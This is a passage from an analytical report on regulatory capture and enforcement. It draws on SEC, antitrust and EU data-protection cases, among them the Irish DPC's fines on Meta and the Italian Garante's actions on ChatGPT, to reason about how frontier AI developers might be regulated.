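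On these criteria, a large European Commission fine against a frontier developer would resemble an SEC lawsuit, since the developer can challenge it in court. A technical compliance dialogue that ends without a case would be more like a patent application, because the company knows how generous the officials were and outsiders don't. If the finance and patent studies are a guide, officials are more likely to do favours in these dialogues than in setting the size of a published fine. Having a second team review each decision to close a matter would make such favours harder.

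### Promotion as a rival reward

SEC lawyers can also advance without leaving the agency. *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz 2021) studies whether the prospect of promotion changes how they enforce the law. It uses court documents and personnel records to link SEC enforcement lawyers to their cases between 2002 and 2017. The 2019 version covers 1,914 lawyers and 3,178 civil actions.

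He measured a lawyer's incentive mainly by the pay rise the next promotion would bring, which averaged 23%. Two lawyers in the same office and grade can have different incentives because the one with the lower salary would gain more from a promotion. Lawyers with more to gain took part in more cases, particularly cases alleging serious misconduct, and in tougher settlements. Going from the weakest tenth of incentives to the strongest tenth raised the probability of enforcement by 11 percentage points, or 16% of the average.

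Lower-paid lawyers may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so Kalmenovitz also studied a 2002 change in SEC pay. The agency moved its staff to a new pay scale and rounded each salary up to the nearest step. Some people got larger raises than others for reasons unrelated to their work, which left them with less to gain from promotion. Within this small group, too, weaker incentives went with less enforcement.

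The emphasis on serious cases is some evidence against the fear that ambitious officials mainly pursue easy ones. But the study doesn't show whether the additional cases were justified, and it is unclear how much total enforcement increased. According to Drexel LeBow's *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, a summary from a university where Kalmenovitz worked, promotion incentives affect how the agency divides cases among its lawyers. If ambitious lawyers only take over cases their colleagues would have brought anyway, companies face no greater risk. However, offices with larger pay gaps did file more cases, which suggests that total enforcement rose at least somewhat.

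Rewards inside an agency can encourage staff to leave it. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026), in *Escaping Pay for Performance*, examined American financial regulators that introduced performance pay between 1981 and 2006, using records on 30,000 employees. They found that staff worked harder, but voluntary departures from government rose by 43% to 57%, and the more able regulators resigned for better jobs in the private sector. An agency that rewards visible results may also help its best staff show other employers what they can do.

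### The people who set the agenda

Agency heads can affect enforcement more broadly than trial lawyers, because they can decide that a whole category of cases isn't worth bringing. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) follows the careers of about 500 people who led 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. It classes leaders as revolving-door regulators if they worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after leading the agency. In the earlier version by Duchin and Wang, agencies under these leaders brought 53% more enforcement actions a year than agencies under other leaders, and total penalties were 486% higher.

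Those estimates compare leaders of the same agency and allow for differences between years, but the penalty figure still warrants caution. A few enormous settlements can dominate a total in dollars, and a case that ends under one leader may have begun under another. Presidents also choose leaders for particular purposes. Since these leaders had worked in industry before as well as after, the comparison can't separate the effect of hoping for a future job from the benefits of past experience. The study is good evidence that leaders from industry don't usually stop enforcing the law, but weaker evidence that the hope of a job makes them enforce it more.

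Revolving-door leaders were also roughly 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity. This fits Zheng's suggestion that officials who expect to sell advice later will prefer rules that people need advice about. The same motive could therefore lead officials to enforce more but also to make worse law.

Cox and Thomas are more worried about leaders than about staff. Until the early 1980s, the heads of the SEC's divisions had nearly always risen through its ranks, but from the late 1990s the agency increasingly recruited them from the private sector. Division heads set priorities and shape how staff think about problems, and no one reviews those choices the way managers review a case. Conflicts of interest can also keep leaders out of investigations. Mary Jo White, who came from a large defence law firm to chair the SEC in 2013, had to withdraw from more than four dozen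 because of her own or her husband's legal work.

Duchin and colleagues' findings don't really answer this concern. An agency can bring more cases in total while neglecting the ones that would hurt its leaders' former colleagues most. To test for that, researchers would need to know which kinds of cases a division head decided not to pursue, and agencies rarely record those decisions publicly.

SEC lawyers don't take jobs at law firms that specialise in representing shareholders who sue over losses from fraud. The work uses much of the same law as SEC enforcement and pays very well. If employers mainly want skill at building cases against companies, these firms should be hiring SEC lawyers too.

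*The Non-Revolving Door* (Platt, 2021) found that SEC enforcement lawyers almost never leave to represent shareholders in lawsuits. None of the ten leading shareholder firms employed anyone with recent SEC experience to do this work, and none of the enforcement lawyers Platt identified at the SEC in 2015 had left to do it. Among the enforcement division's upper and middle managers in January 2020, 85% had worked for defence firms and none for shareholder firms.

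Platt offers two explanations. SEC lawyers may have absorbed the defence bar's low opinion of shareholder lawsuits, which would be an example of Kwak's cultural capture. They deal with defence lawyers throughout an investigation but rarely meet the lawyers who sue for shareholders. Or an SEC lawyer's main selling point may be connections at the agency, which are worth much more to a company under investigation than to a shareholder suing in court. The second explanation would count against the human-capital hypothesis. But knowing how the SEC decides whom to charge is a form of expertise that is also worth more to a defence firm, so the lack of moves to shareholders' law firms doesn't show whether the hypothesis is wrong.

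Some SEC lawyers move to firms that represent whistleblowers, who can earn rewards for reporting violations to the agency. According to Platt's summary for ProMarket, one firm led by five former SEC officials had won about a quarter of all the money paid out by the SEC's whistleblower programme by September 2020. This work supports enforcement, but it depends on dealing with the SEC, so both knowledge and connections would help.

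Former AI enforcers who want to keep bringing cases against developers may have even fewer potential employers. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits under their frontier AI laws, so those laws won't create work for private law firms that would hire officials because they had been tough enforcers.

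## Antitrust agencies: ambitious cases and political dismissals

In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division share the work of stopping monopolies and harmful mergers. Antitrust lawyers have many private employers to choose from, because every large merger requires lawyers who understand how the government evaluates deals.

In *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Robert Katzmann argued that career plans influenced which cases the FTC brought. Its young lawyers wanted trial experience to take into private practice. A modest case about one company's conduct could soon get them into a courtroom, but a "structural" case, meant to reshape a whole industry, might outlast their time at the agency. Of the 170 lawyers in the FTC's competition bureau in 1975, only 20 had been there before 1970. The FTC began a structural case against the big oil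 companies in 1973. According to Pitofsky's 1981 review of the book, *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy*, the case used 12% to 14% of the agency's antitrust budget each year and was still at an early stage of exchanging evidence when Katzmann wrote. The FTC dropped it later in 1981.

Katzmann thought the FTC's economists had the opposite incentive, because their professional standing depended on opposing needless interference in markets. Pitofsky, then an FTC commissioner, doubted that economists and lawyers differed so much, because many economists were leaving for consulting firms that valued litigation experience.

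The FTC's history also suggests that careers were only part of the explanation. In the early 1960s about 89% of its competition cases concerned price discrimination, usually after a small business had complained. These cases were manageable and gave quick, visible results. By the late 1970s the share had fallen to 6%, and the agency was bringing cases against oil companies and cereal makers. Its lawyers presumably wanted trial experience in both periods, but the leadership and budget had changed, and Pitofsky describes a change in the commission's idea of what Congress wanted.

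### Where antitrust officials go next

The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against such moves, has published more recent figures. For *The Revolving Door In Federal Antitrust Enforcement*, it used freedom-of-information requests to trace staff who left the FTC's competition and economics bureaus and the Antitrust Division's civil merger section. More than half of the lawyers went to large law firms that mainly represent corporations. Almost half of the economists went to consulting firms or to companies that make many acquisitions, including Amazon, Facebook and Apple. This supports Pitofsky's point about economists.

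Senior officials make similar moves. The campaign group Public Citizen found that 31 of 41 top FTC officials over two decades had served corporate interests before or after their time in office, as cited in Revolving Door Project's *The Top Revolving Door Jobs for Ex-FTC Lawyers and Economists* (2020). In *Two Cheers for the Revolving Door*, Calkins and Straus (2025) consider this movement inevitable and in many ways useful, but are struck by how many commissioners leave for corporate law firms without having come from one.

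These figures show where people went, but not how they treated companies beforehand. James Weingarten, the FTC's chief trial counsel, joined the law firm Milbank in June 2024 with a mixed record of challenging mergers. *A Q&A with James Weingarten* (Langlois 2024) lists three that he had fought. The FTC had lost in court over Microsoft's purchase of Activision, Sanofi had given up its deal with Maze, and the challenge to Kroger's purchase of Albertsons was still open. If Milbank cared about his record, it evidently didn't require a perfect one. An official who expects law firms to hire this way has less reason to avoid difficult cases or weak ones.

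### Five technology cases

In late 2020 the two agencies began suing the largest technology companies. Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for criticising Amazon, chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025 and became the best-known defender of this approach.

| Case | Ruling | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC against Meta's purchase of Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software | January 2023: judge refuses to pause the deal | None | FTC dropped the case in February 2023 |
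| FTC against Microsoft's purchase of Activision, a games company | July 2023: judge refuses to pause the deal | None | Appeals court sided with Microsoft in May 2025, and the FTC dropped the case |
| FTC against Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp | November 2025: judge finds that Meta has no monopoly | None | FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case |
| Justice Department against Google over search | August 2024: judge finds an illegal monopoly | September 2025: limits on exclusive contracts and some sharing of data, but no sale of the Chrome browser | Both sides appealed in early 2026 |
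| Justice Department against Google over advertising technology | April 2025: judge finds illegal monopolies | September 2026: changes in conduct, but no break-up | Justice Department has left open an appeal |

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts the agencies' record in breaking up large technology companies as no wins and three losses, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

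The three monopoly cases lasted longer than the officials who started them stayed in office. Donald Trump's first administration sued Google over search and Meta over its acquisitions. It took almost five years for the Google case to reach a decision on remedies and for the government to lose the Meta case. By then, most of the officials who received publicity for the suits in 2020 had left.

The delay may also have helped Meta. The FTC accused it of monopolising "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends. By the time of the trial, people were spending much of their time watching strangers' videos, and TikTok was an obvious rival. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust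 Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still pressing its appeal in October. A case about a frontier model could go out of date much faster, because the developer may have replaced the model before a judge hears any evidence.

### Overreach or overdue enforcement

Critics read the table as evidence that the agency preferred bold theories to good cases. Beales and Muris (2024), in *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission*, accuse the Biden-era leadership of breaking the agency's norms. They devote a chapter to managing career staff, whom a chair needs in order to change policy. Muris chaired the FTC under George W. Bush. In July 2023, Legal Newsline's *As court losses mount, Khan remakes FTC with like-minded hires* reported that 71 staff lawyers had left since 2021.

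The merger theories were ambitious. Meta and Within didn't compete much when Meta made its offer. But the FTC argued that Meta would otherwise have built its own fitness app, so the purchase removed a future competitor. In the Activision case, the FTC's main worry was that Microsoft would withhold popular games from rival consoles and subscription services.

Defenders of ambitious cases reply that a lost case can still improve the law. The judge in the Within case accepted that a merger can be illegal because it removes a likely future competitor. He ruled against the FTC because it hadn't shown that Meta was likely enough to enter the market by itself. Agencies now know what they have to prove in such a case, and companies know that courts may accept the theory.

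They also point to mergers that never reached a ruling. Nvidia gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, two months after the FTC sued, though British and European regulators were also objecting. Khan herself said she didn't measure success by a perfect record in court.

The Activision deal is a useful test because a second agency examined it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked it in 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the country "bad for business". Microsoft then restructured its offer, and the CMA approved the $69 billion deal. The BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reports that Smith later described the authority as "tough and fair". The CMA's objections concerned games streamed over the internet and were narrower than the FTC's, which may explain part of the difference in outcomes. But the CMA could also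 prohibit the deal on its own authority and leave Microsoft to appeal, while the FTC had to persuade a judge first. An agency's record in court therefore partly reflects its powers. In frontier AI, the European Commission can act first and leave the company to appeal, as the CMA could, while state attorneys general must first persuade a judge.

The Google cases are hard to dismiss as publicity, since the Justice Department proved illegal monopolies in both. The dispute is over remedies. In the advertising case, the department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX, its online advertising exchange, and the software publishers use to manage their ad space. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to retool the system but refused the break-up. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts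 behavioral remedies*, adds that she also refused to make Google publish the logic its software uses to run auctions.

People who already thought the department had asked for too much could take the court's order as confirmation. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks the court did too little and that the two Google rulings together barely affect the company's monopolies. The department praised the order but kept an appeal open, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

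### What would decide between the two readings

The obvious measure is how often the agencies win, but that rate is based on few cases. Covington's *Biden-Era M&A Data Shows Continuity, Not Revolution* (2025) calculates that they won 74.1% of litigated merger challenges under Biden, a lower rate than in Trump's first term or either of Obama's. If that was 20 wins in 27 cases, for example, winning two more of those cases would have raised the rate to 81%.

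An agency's win rate, like a prosecutor's conviction rate, depends on which cases it takes. Suppose one agency brings 20 straightforward merger cases, each with a 90% chance of success, and wins 18. Another does the same, then brings ten hard cases with a 40% chance each and wins four. Its win rate is 73% instead of 90%, although it has stopped four more mergers. Whether the extra cases were worthwhile depends on the six it lost. If those mergers were harmless, the agency imposed months of delay and legal costs on companies that had done nothing wrong.

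A fair comparison would therefore need an estimate of each case's difficulty, made without knowledge of the result. Experienced lawyers could read old case files with the outcomes removed and estimate the agency's chance of winning. An agency that won about as often as the lawyers expected would be choosing hard cases deliberately, while one that won much less often would be misjudging its cases or bringing them for some other reason.

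Abandoned mergers are also ambiguous evidence of an agency's success. Companies walk away when they expect to lose, but also when their financing is about to expire or a key employee won't wait. Comparing the abandoned deals with similar ones that went to trial would help. If judges usually blocked the similar deals, the agency probably deserved the credit, but if judges usually let them through, the agency was winning by delay.

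The effect on later deals matters most and is the hardest to measure, because there are no filings for mergers that companies decided not to propose. Researchers could look at which kinds of proposals became rarer. Good enforcement should mainly reduce proposals for mergers between close competitors in markets with few companies. If proposals for harmless mergers fell just as much, companies had learned only that the agency was dangerous, which is the problem with the overreaching agency described at the start.

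### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

In January 2025, ten days into Trump's second term, the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networking equipment to large organisations. In late June, shortly before the trial, the department settled. HPE could buy Juniper if it sold a smaller networking business and licensed some of Juniper's software to competitors.

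The dispute is about how the Justice Department and HPE reached their settlement. Lawyers in the Antitrust Division had rejected HPE's earlier proposals, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (August 2026). The order also mentions news reports of deals made in Washington bars, retaliatory firings and outside lobbyists who got around the usual procedures. In July 2025 the department fired two senior division officials, Roger Alford and William Rinner. Law360 reported that September that one fired deputy had accused lobbyists of "playing [a] dangerous game". Gail Slater, who led the division, left in February 2026.

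Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest. The attorneys general of 12 states and the District of Columbia intervened to oppose the HPE settlement. At a November 2025 hearing in the same court (2025), a lawyer for Colorado said there had been no comparable improper lobbying since the Nixon era, before Congress passed the act. He cited public reports that HPE had hired lobbyists close to the administration to approach senior officials.

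Judge Casey Pitts approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. In a passage quoted by Gibson Dunn, HPE's law firm, he gave three reasons: the government might have lost at trial because the companies' market shares were relatively low, the settlement required HPE to give up assets that could help competitors, and the government might drop the case if he refused.

MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026) reports that a senior official in the division called the states' challenge a "politically motivated charade" by Democrats and pointed out that no customer had objected. The lack of objections is some evidence that the merger was harmless, but Stigler's argument about small losses applies here too. A company that expects to pay slightly more for its wireless network has little reason to write to a court. The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed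 HPE-Juniper Decision*, by a law professor whose work the judge had cited, argues that the judge misunderstood the role that evidence of corruption should play in the decision.

These events are consistent with both the capture view, in which well-connected lobbyists got HPE a lenient settlement even though the staff's case was strong, and the overreach view, in which the case was weak and political superiors stopped an agency that had gone too far. The judge's doubts about the trial give the overreach view some support, but they don't explain why the department would fire people for disagreeing.

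Judge Pitts's third reason shows that courts can't make an agency pursue a good case, though they can stop it from winning a bad one. *HPE settlement judge cites limited power to shape US DOJ antitrust settlements* (Kowarski, Eichelberger and May, 2026) reports that Pitts stressed the department had no duty to keep litigating if a court rejected its compromise. Courts therefore protect much better against overreach than against leniency, and this would also hold for most decisions to drop a case against an AI developer.

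Companies can draw a lesson from HPE without knowing who was right about it. In the first section's example, the sound agency gives a developer reason to spend up to €150 million on complying. Suppose developers come to believe that lobbying could end half of all cases, whether or not the company had broken the rules, and that lobbyists cost little compared with the fine. The chance of a penalty would halve for both violators and compliant developers, so complying would be worth only €75 million. A developer that would have paid €100 million to comply would now hire lobbyists instead.

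It is less clear how much the affair weakened the division. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* cites an estimate that the division lost at least 86 lawyers and economists after Trump's second term began. But the whole Justice Department lost 21% of its lawyers between the end of 2024 and March 2026, so many of those who left the division might have gone anyway.

### A new chair for the British authority

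On 21 January 2025 the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the CMA, with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business until 2020. Bokkerink had served less than half of a five-year term. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), Bokkerink resigned and had delivered on all five of his priorities. The BBC reported that ministers had ousted him because they weren't convinced the CMA was focused enough on growth, and that they wanted to send a signal while courting investors in Davos. Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025) reports that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said in Davos that he had a "different strategic approach". As he left, Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming vulnerable to "short term expediency or vested interests".

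The CMA blocked no mergers in 2025. When members of parliament raised this in the Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026), Gurr answered that it had blocked one in 2024 and one already in 2026, and that such small numbers vary by chance. He is right about the arithmetic, since an authority that blocked one merger a year on average would by chance block none in more than a third of years.

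Other figures are harder to attribute to luck. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* reports that in the 2025–26 financial year the CMA opened fewer initial merger investigations than in any other year of the current system. The CMA had planned for 200 people to work on its new powers over large digital companies, but the number actually doing so fell by 16% to 62. It designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms for special regulation, then proposed to accept informal commitments from both companies instead of imposing binding rules.

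The figures don't show that the new chair caused the change, because the government also gave the CMA written instructions to support growth, and a budgeting error forced the agency to cut staff. There is also little sign that Amazon in particular benefited. Gurr told the committee that he had sold his Amazon shares when he became interim chair, and he has reportedly withdrawn from any decision on whether to investigate the company for special regulation.

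He also told the committee that ministers should set the authority's general direction and leave individual cases to independent experts, and that nobody had interfered in a case during his first year. That division of labour is reasonable, but ministers can still influence cases without intervening directly. They appoint the panel of experts that decides on the largest mergers, and in early 2026 they were consulting on abolishing it. Staff also saw one chair leave early for being insufficiently keen on growth, so they don't need instructions to know what ministers want in the next merger case.

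openDemocracy reports that the committee found Gurr suitable but criticised the government for considering only one candidate. He became permanent chair on 27 February 2026. The committee also asked ministers to make clear that they expected rigorous use of the digital powers, so the authority now faces opposing political pressures.

### Pressure from above

Antitrust provides the clearest recent support for the political-control view. British enforcement softened after the government and the regulator's chair changed, and no scandal could explain the shift. In the HPE case, the staff who might have hoped for jobs at corporate law firms resisted settling, but their superiors settled anyway, so a ban on such jobs would not have prevented the settlement.

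The Google search and Meta monopoly cases both survived two changes of president, but they are weak counterexamples to this because politicians in both parties wanted to see the companies in court. The agencies never had to choose between the evidence and what their political superiors wanted. A strong case against a company that the White House favours would be a better test. The FTC once had more legal protection from that kind of pressure than the Antitrust Division, but a Supreme Court ruling has since left it just as beholden to the White House, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

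## Data-protection authorities: one law, lenient and aggressive enforcers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, with the same duties and maximum fines in every member state. National authorities enforce it. Critics call Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) soft on American technology companies, while Italy's authority, the Garante, is known for acting before the others and blocked ChatGPT four months after its launch. Both apply the same law to many of the same companies, so the difference in their behaviour must come largely from the authorities themselves and the conditions they work under.

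### How the big cases reach Dublin

A company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with one "lead" authority, in the country where it has its main EU office. For Google, Microsoft, Meta and most other large American technology firms, that country is Ireland, as the privacy campaign group noyb points out. The lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned. They can object that the draft overlooks a violation or sets too low a fine. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, issues a binding decision that the lead authority must follow in its own.

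This arrangement has gaps. Any authority can take provisional measures in an emergency, and a company without an office in the EU has no lead authority, so the authority in each member state can act against it there.

The drafts are unusually useful for studying leniency. In a GDPR dispute, the Board's decision shows what the lead authority proposed and how other authorities responded, whereas researchers on the SEC never learn what penalty its lawyers privately thought was enough.

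### What Ireland proposed and what it imposed

Judged by its fines, Ireland's Data Protection Commission hardly looks lenient. It has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its 2025 total was €530.8 million, nearly all from one fine on TikTok for transferring European users' data to China. MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* gives the total for all national authorities, which puts Ireland's share at 46%.

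Much of the money, though, was other countries' idea.

| Final decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising, December 2022 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, personalised advertising, December 2022 | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook, data transfers to the United States, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

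Eight authorities objected to the WhatsApp draft, according to BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) acknowledges in its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* that the Board explicitly instructed it to raise the fine. In the two advertising cases, the Board raised the fines and also rejected the DPC's view that Meta could justify the advertising by its contract with users. In the transfers case, the DPC had already proposed making Facebook suspend the transfers, which might have cost Meta more than a fine, but it thought an additional fine was unnecessary.

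The fines in the four drafts total at most €109 million, compared with €1.815 billion in the final decisions. Objections from other authorities therefore added at least €1.7 billion, or about 42% of all the fines Ireland has imposed.

The DPC later sued the Board, which had ordered it in the December 2022 decisions to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data. The DPC argued that the Board had no power to order this. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025 and made the DPC pay the costs. The lawsuit is weaker evidence of leniency than the drafts are. It is odd for a regulator to go to court to avoid investigating a company, but the DPC was disputing the Board's power to set its workload, and most agencies would resist outsiders who tried to do that.

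More recent drafts have fared better. The other authorities accepted the TikTok decision without a dispute.

### Four billion euros, of which twenty million has arrived

By early 2026 the DPC had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines, or 0.5 per cent. *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (Foxe, 2026) gives the yearly figures, using data released under Ireland's freedom-of-information law. About €17 million came from fines imposed in 2022. Companies and public bodies had paid €125,000 of the 2025 fines, the same amount the DPC fined a Dublin education board over a data breach. The board didn't contest that fine.

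Under Irish law, the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it and any appeal by the company has been decided. Nearly every large company appeals. In spring 2026, 13 of the 15 large investigations the DPC had finished were in litigation, and the authority had more than 40 active court cases (Bracy, 2026, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*). Many of the fines depend on WhatsApp's challenge to the 2021 decision. That case began with complaints in 2018 and was still in the EU's courts eight years later.

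Delay weakens a fine even when the company eventually pays. Suppose a company expects to pay €530 million after eight years of appeals, earns 8% a year on the money in the meantime and owes no interest on the fine. The fine costs it about €286 million in today's money. If the company also thinks it has an even chance of winning, the expected cost, which is F in the formula from the first section, falls to €143 million, or about 27% of the announced fine.

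Courts can suspend orders too. The DPC had told TikTok to make its data transfers comply with the law within six months or stop them. TikTok said following the order would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, far more than the fine. In November 2025 Ireland's High Court suspended the order until it hears TikTok's appeal, on condition that TikTok tell its users more about the transfers. The DPC appealed the suspension to the Supreme Court, which agreed in December to hear the appeal.

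### The Irish defence

Niamh Sweeney, one of the DPC's three commissioners, told a conference in 2026 that fines are an important tool but "not the most impactful". Her example, as Bracy reports it, was that Instagram and TikTok had to make under-18s' accounts private by default and keep reporting to the DPC until it was satisfied. She attributed the delays to Ireland's common-law courts, which examine a regulator's procedures more closely than courts in most of Europe do.

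The Data Protection Commission's own list of lawsuits also gives some support to the defence. Meta asked the High Court to pause one of its appeals until the EU courts had ruled on WhatsApp, and the court agreed. The DPC could have accepted the pause if its officials had wanted to do Meta a favour, but it appealed and won in May 2025. The DPC has no financial stake in the size of its fines, because the money goes to the Irish treasury.

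The list covers only decisions the DPC issued. The DPC also recorded 498 supervisory contacts with the multinational technology sector in 2025, 352 of them directly with technology companies. Some of these exchanges may have prevented violations, which the DPC says is their purpose. They also resemble the low-profile decisions in which patent examiners favoured their future employers.

### A commissioner from Meta

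Sweeney's appointment has drawn more criticism than any of these contacts. She spent more than six years at Meta, first as head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and then as WhatsApp's director of public policy for Europe. She later worked for the payments company Stripe. The Irish government announced her appointment in September 2025, and she began a five-year term on 13 October.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the process used to appoint a former Meta lobbyist to Ireland's Data Protection Commission lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest. It also objected that the selection panel included no technical experts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reports that a rival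 candidate lodged a complaint because one panel member had previously worked as a lawyer for large technology companies. The Department of Justice replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the process, according to Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*. The European Commission said it had no power to intervene, but the council disputes this and says the Commission has acted against Belgium over similar behaviour, according to RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*.

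Sweeney thinks that some scrutiny is appropriate and that regulators need more people who know the industry. She and her two colleagues agreed that she would stay out of decisions on Meta matters that arose between 2015 and 2021 and Stripe matters from 2021 and 2022. As described, the agreement would still allow her to take part in decisions about what Meta has done since she left, such as training AI models on personal data.

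The American studies give grounds for both hope and fear about Sweeney, since SEC accountants missed more of their old firms' errors but agencies led by people from industry brought more cases. She took office after every decision in the table above, and every earlier Irish commissioner came from the public sector, as the lawyer Simon McGarr told RTÉ. Helen Dixon, who ran the DPC when it wrote those four drafts, moved to Ireland's telecoms regulator in 2024. So if the drafts were too lenient, it was not because the head of the DPC had come from the technology industry or left for a job in it.

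### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a technical fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante opened an investigation after reading about the incident in the press. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI supplied information and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered a series of changes instead.

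In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had concluded that the company failed to report the fault to the regulator, trained its models without first establishing a legal basis for using personal data, explained its practices poorly and had no system for checking users' ages. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content subject to the regulator's approval. The Garante said OpenAI had failed to carry out an earlier campaign as instructed.

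The Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision, including both penalties, on jurisdictional grounds. OpenAI had set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, and the DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had begun its case three weeks before that recognition. It sent Ireland the parts about continuing violations but kept those about violations it regarded as finished before the change.

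The judge ruled that the Garante should have sent everything to the new lead authority. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless someone has already made a final decision. She also thought the Garante's distinction unworkable, because a court would have to examine the violations in detail just to find out which authority could punish them.

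The Garante overreached in the literal sense by using a power it no longer had. Other national authorities with cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Dublin, so the Garante had good reason to know that its reading was unusual. But the judge considered the question new enough to make each side pay its own costs. She never examined whether OpenAI broke the law, so the annulment is no guide to the quality of the Garante's evidence.

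PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) treats the judgment as proof of a deeper fault in the system, which is that a company under investigation in one country can move the case to another by opening an office there. OpenAI can't have moved to escape the Garante's ban, because it founded its Irish company six days before the ban was imposed, but the next company will know that it has this option.

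### DeepSeek and the routine work

In early 2025 the Garante restricted two Chinese companies' processing of Italian users' data through DeepSeek, a chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within days. The order comes first in the Garante's account of the year (Garante Privacy, 2026). Because DeepSeek had no EU office, the jurisdictional problem that undid the OpenAI fine didn't arise, but the Garante also had nobody in Europe from whom it could easily collect a fine.

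AI cases are a small part of the Garante's work. It adopted 506 corrective measures and penalties in 2025 and collected €37.7 million, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. That is almost twice as much in one year as Ireland collected in six, although the Garante announced far smaller fines. The gap exists partly because few of the Garante's targets are large companies that can fund years of litigation. Article 166 of Italy's data-protection code also lets a company settle by paying half the fine within the time allowed for an appeal. The same article gives the Garante half of each year's fine revenue for inspections and public information, so the Garante, unlike the DPC, has some financial reason to impose fines.

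### Trouble on the Italian board

In January 2026 police searched the Garante's offices. Prosecutors in Rome were investigating all four board members for embezzlement and corruption, and were interested in the authority's relations with ITA Airways (Cimmarusti, *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*). The inquiry followed reports on a television programme that had also raised possible conflicts of interest, including pending cases that affected about a dozen clients of one member's former law firm (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Privacy Guarantor secretary general resigns*). That member, Guido Scorza, resigned the same month. He denied any responsibility but said the authority needed credibility (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Privacy Guarantor*).

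In June, Italy's Court of Auditors formally questioned about €11,000 of the board's spending in 2021, much of it on taxis. The criminal inquiry is much wider and was still going on, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026). Parliament had not filled Scorza's seat by July, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. Such delays are normal in Italy. Becchi (2026), in *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, found 13 late leadership renewals at nine independent authorities since 2014, with an average wait of more than eight months.

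No court has found any of the four guilty. The suspicions concern expenses and possible favours to companies, so they don't fit well with the complaint that the Garante chases headlines. If prosecutors proved the favours, it would mean that Italy's supposedly aggressive authority had been lenient in cases that drew no attention.

### Would more staff have made Ireland tougher?

The DPC had 27 employees in 2014, when it was already responsible for some of the world's largest companies. It has grown quickly.

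| Year | Staff at year's end | Staff who left | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 196 | 45 | Just over €1 billion |
| 2023 | 213 | 24 | €1.55 billion |
| 2024 | 251 | 27 | €652 million |
| 2025 | 295 | 22 | €531 million |

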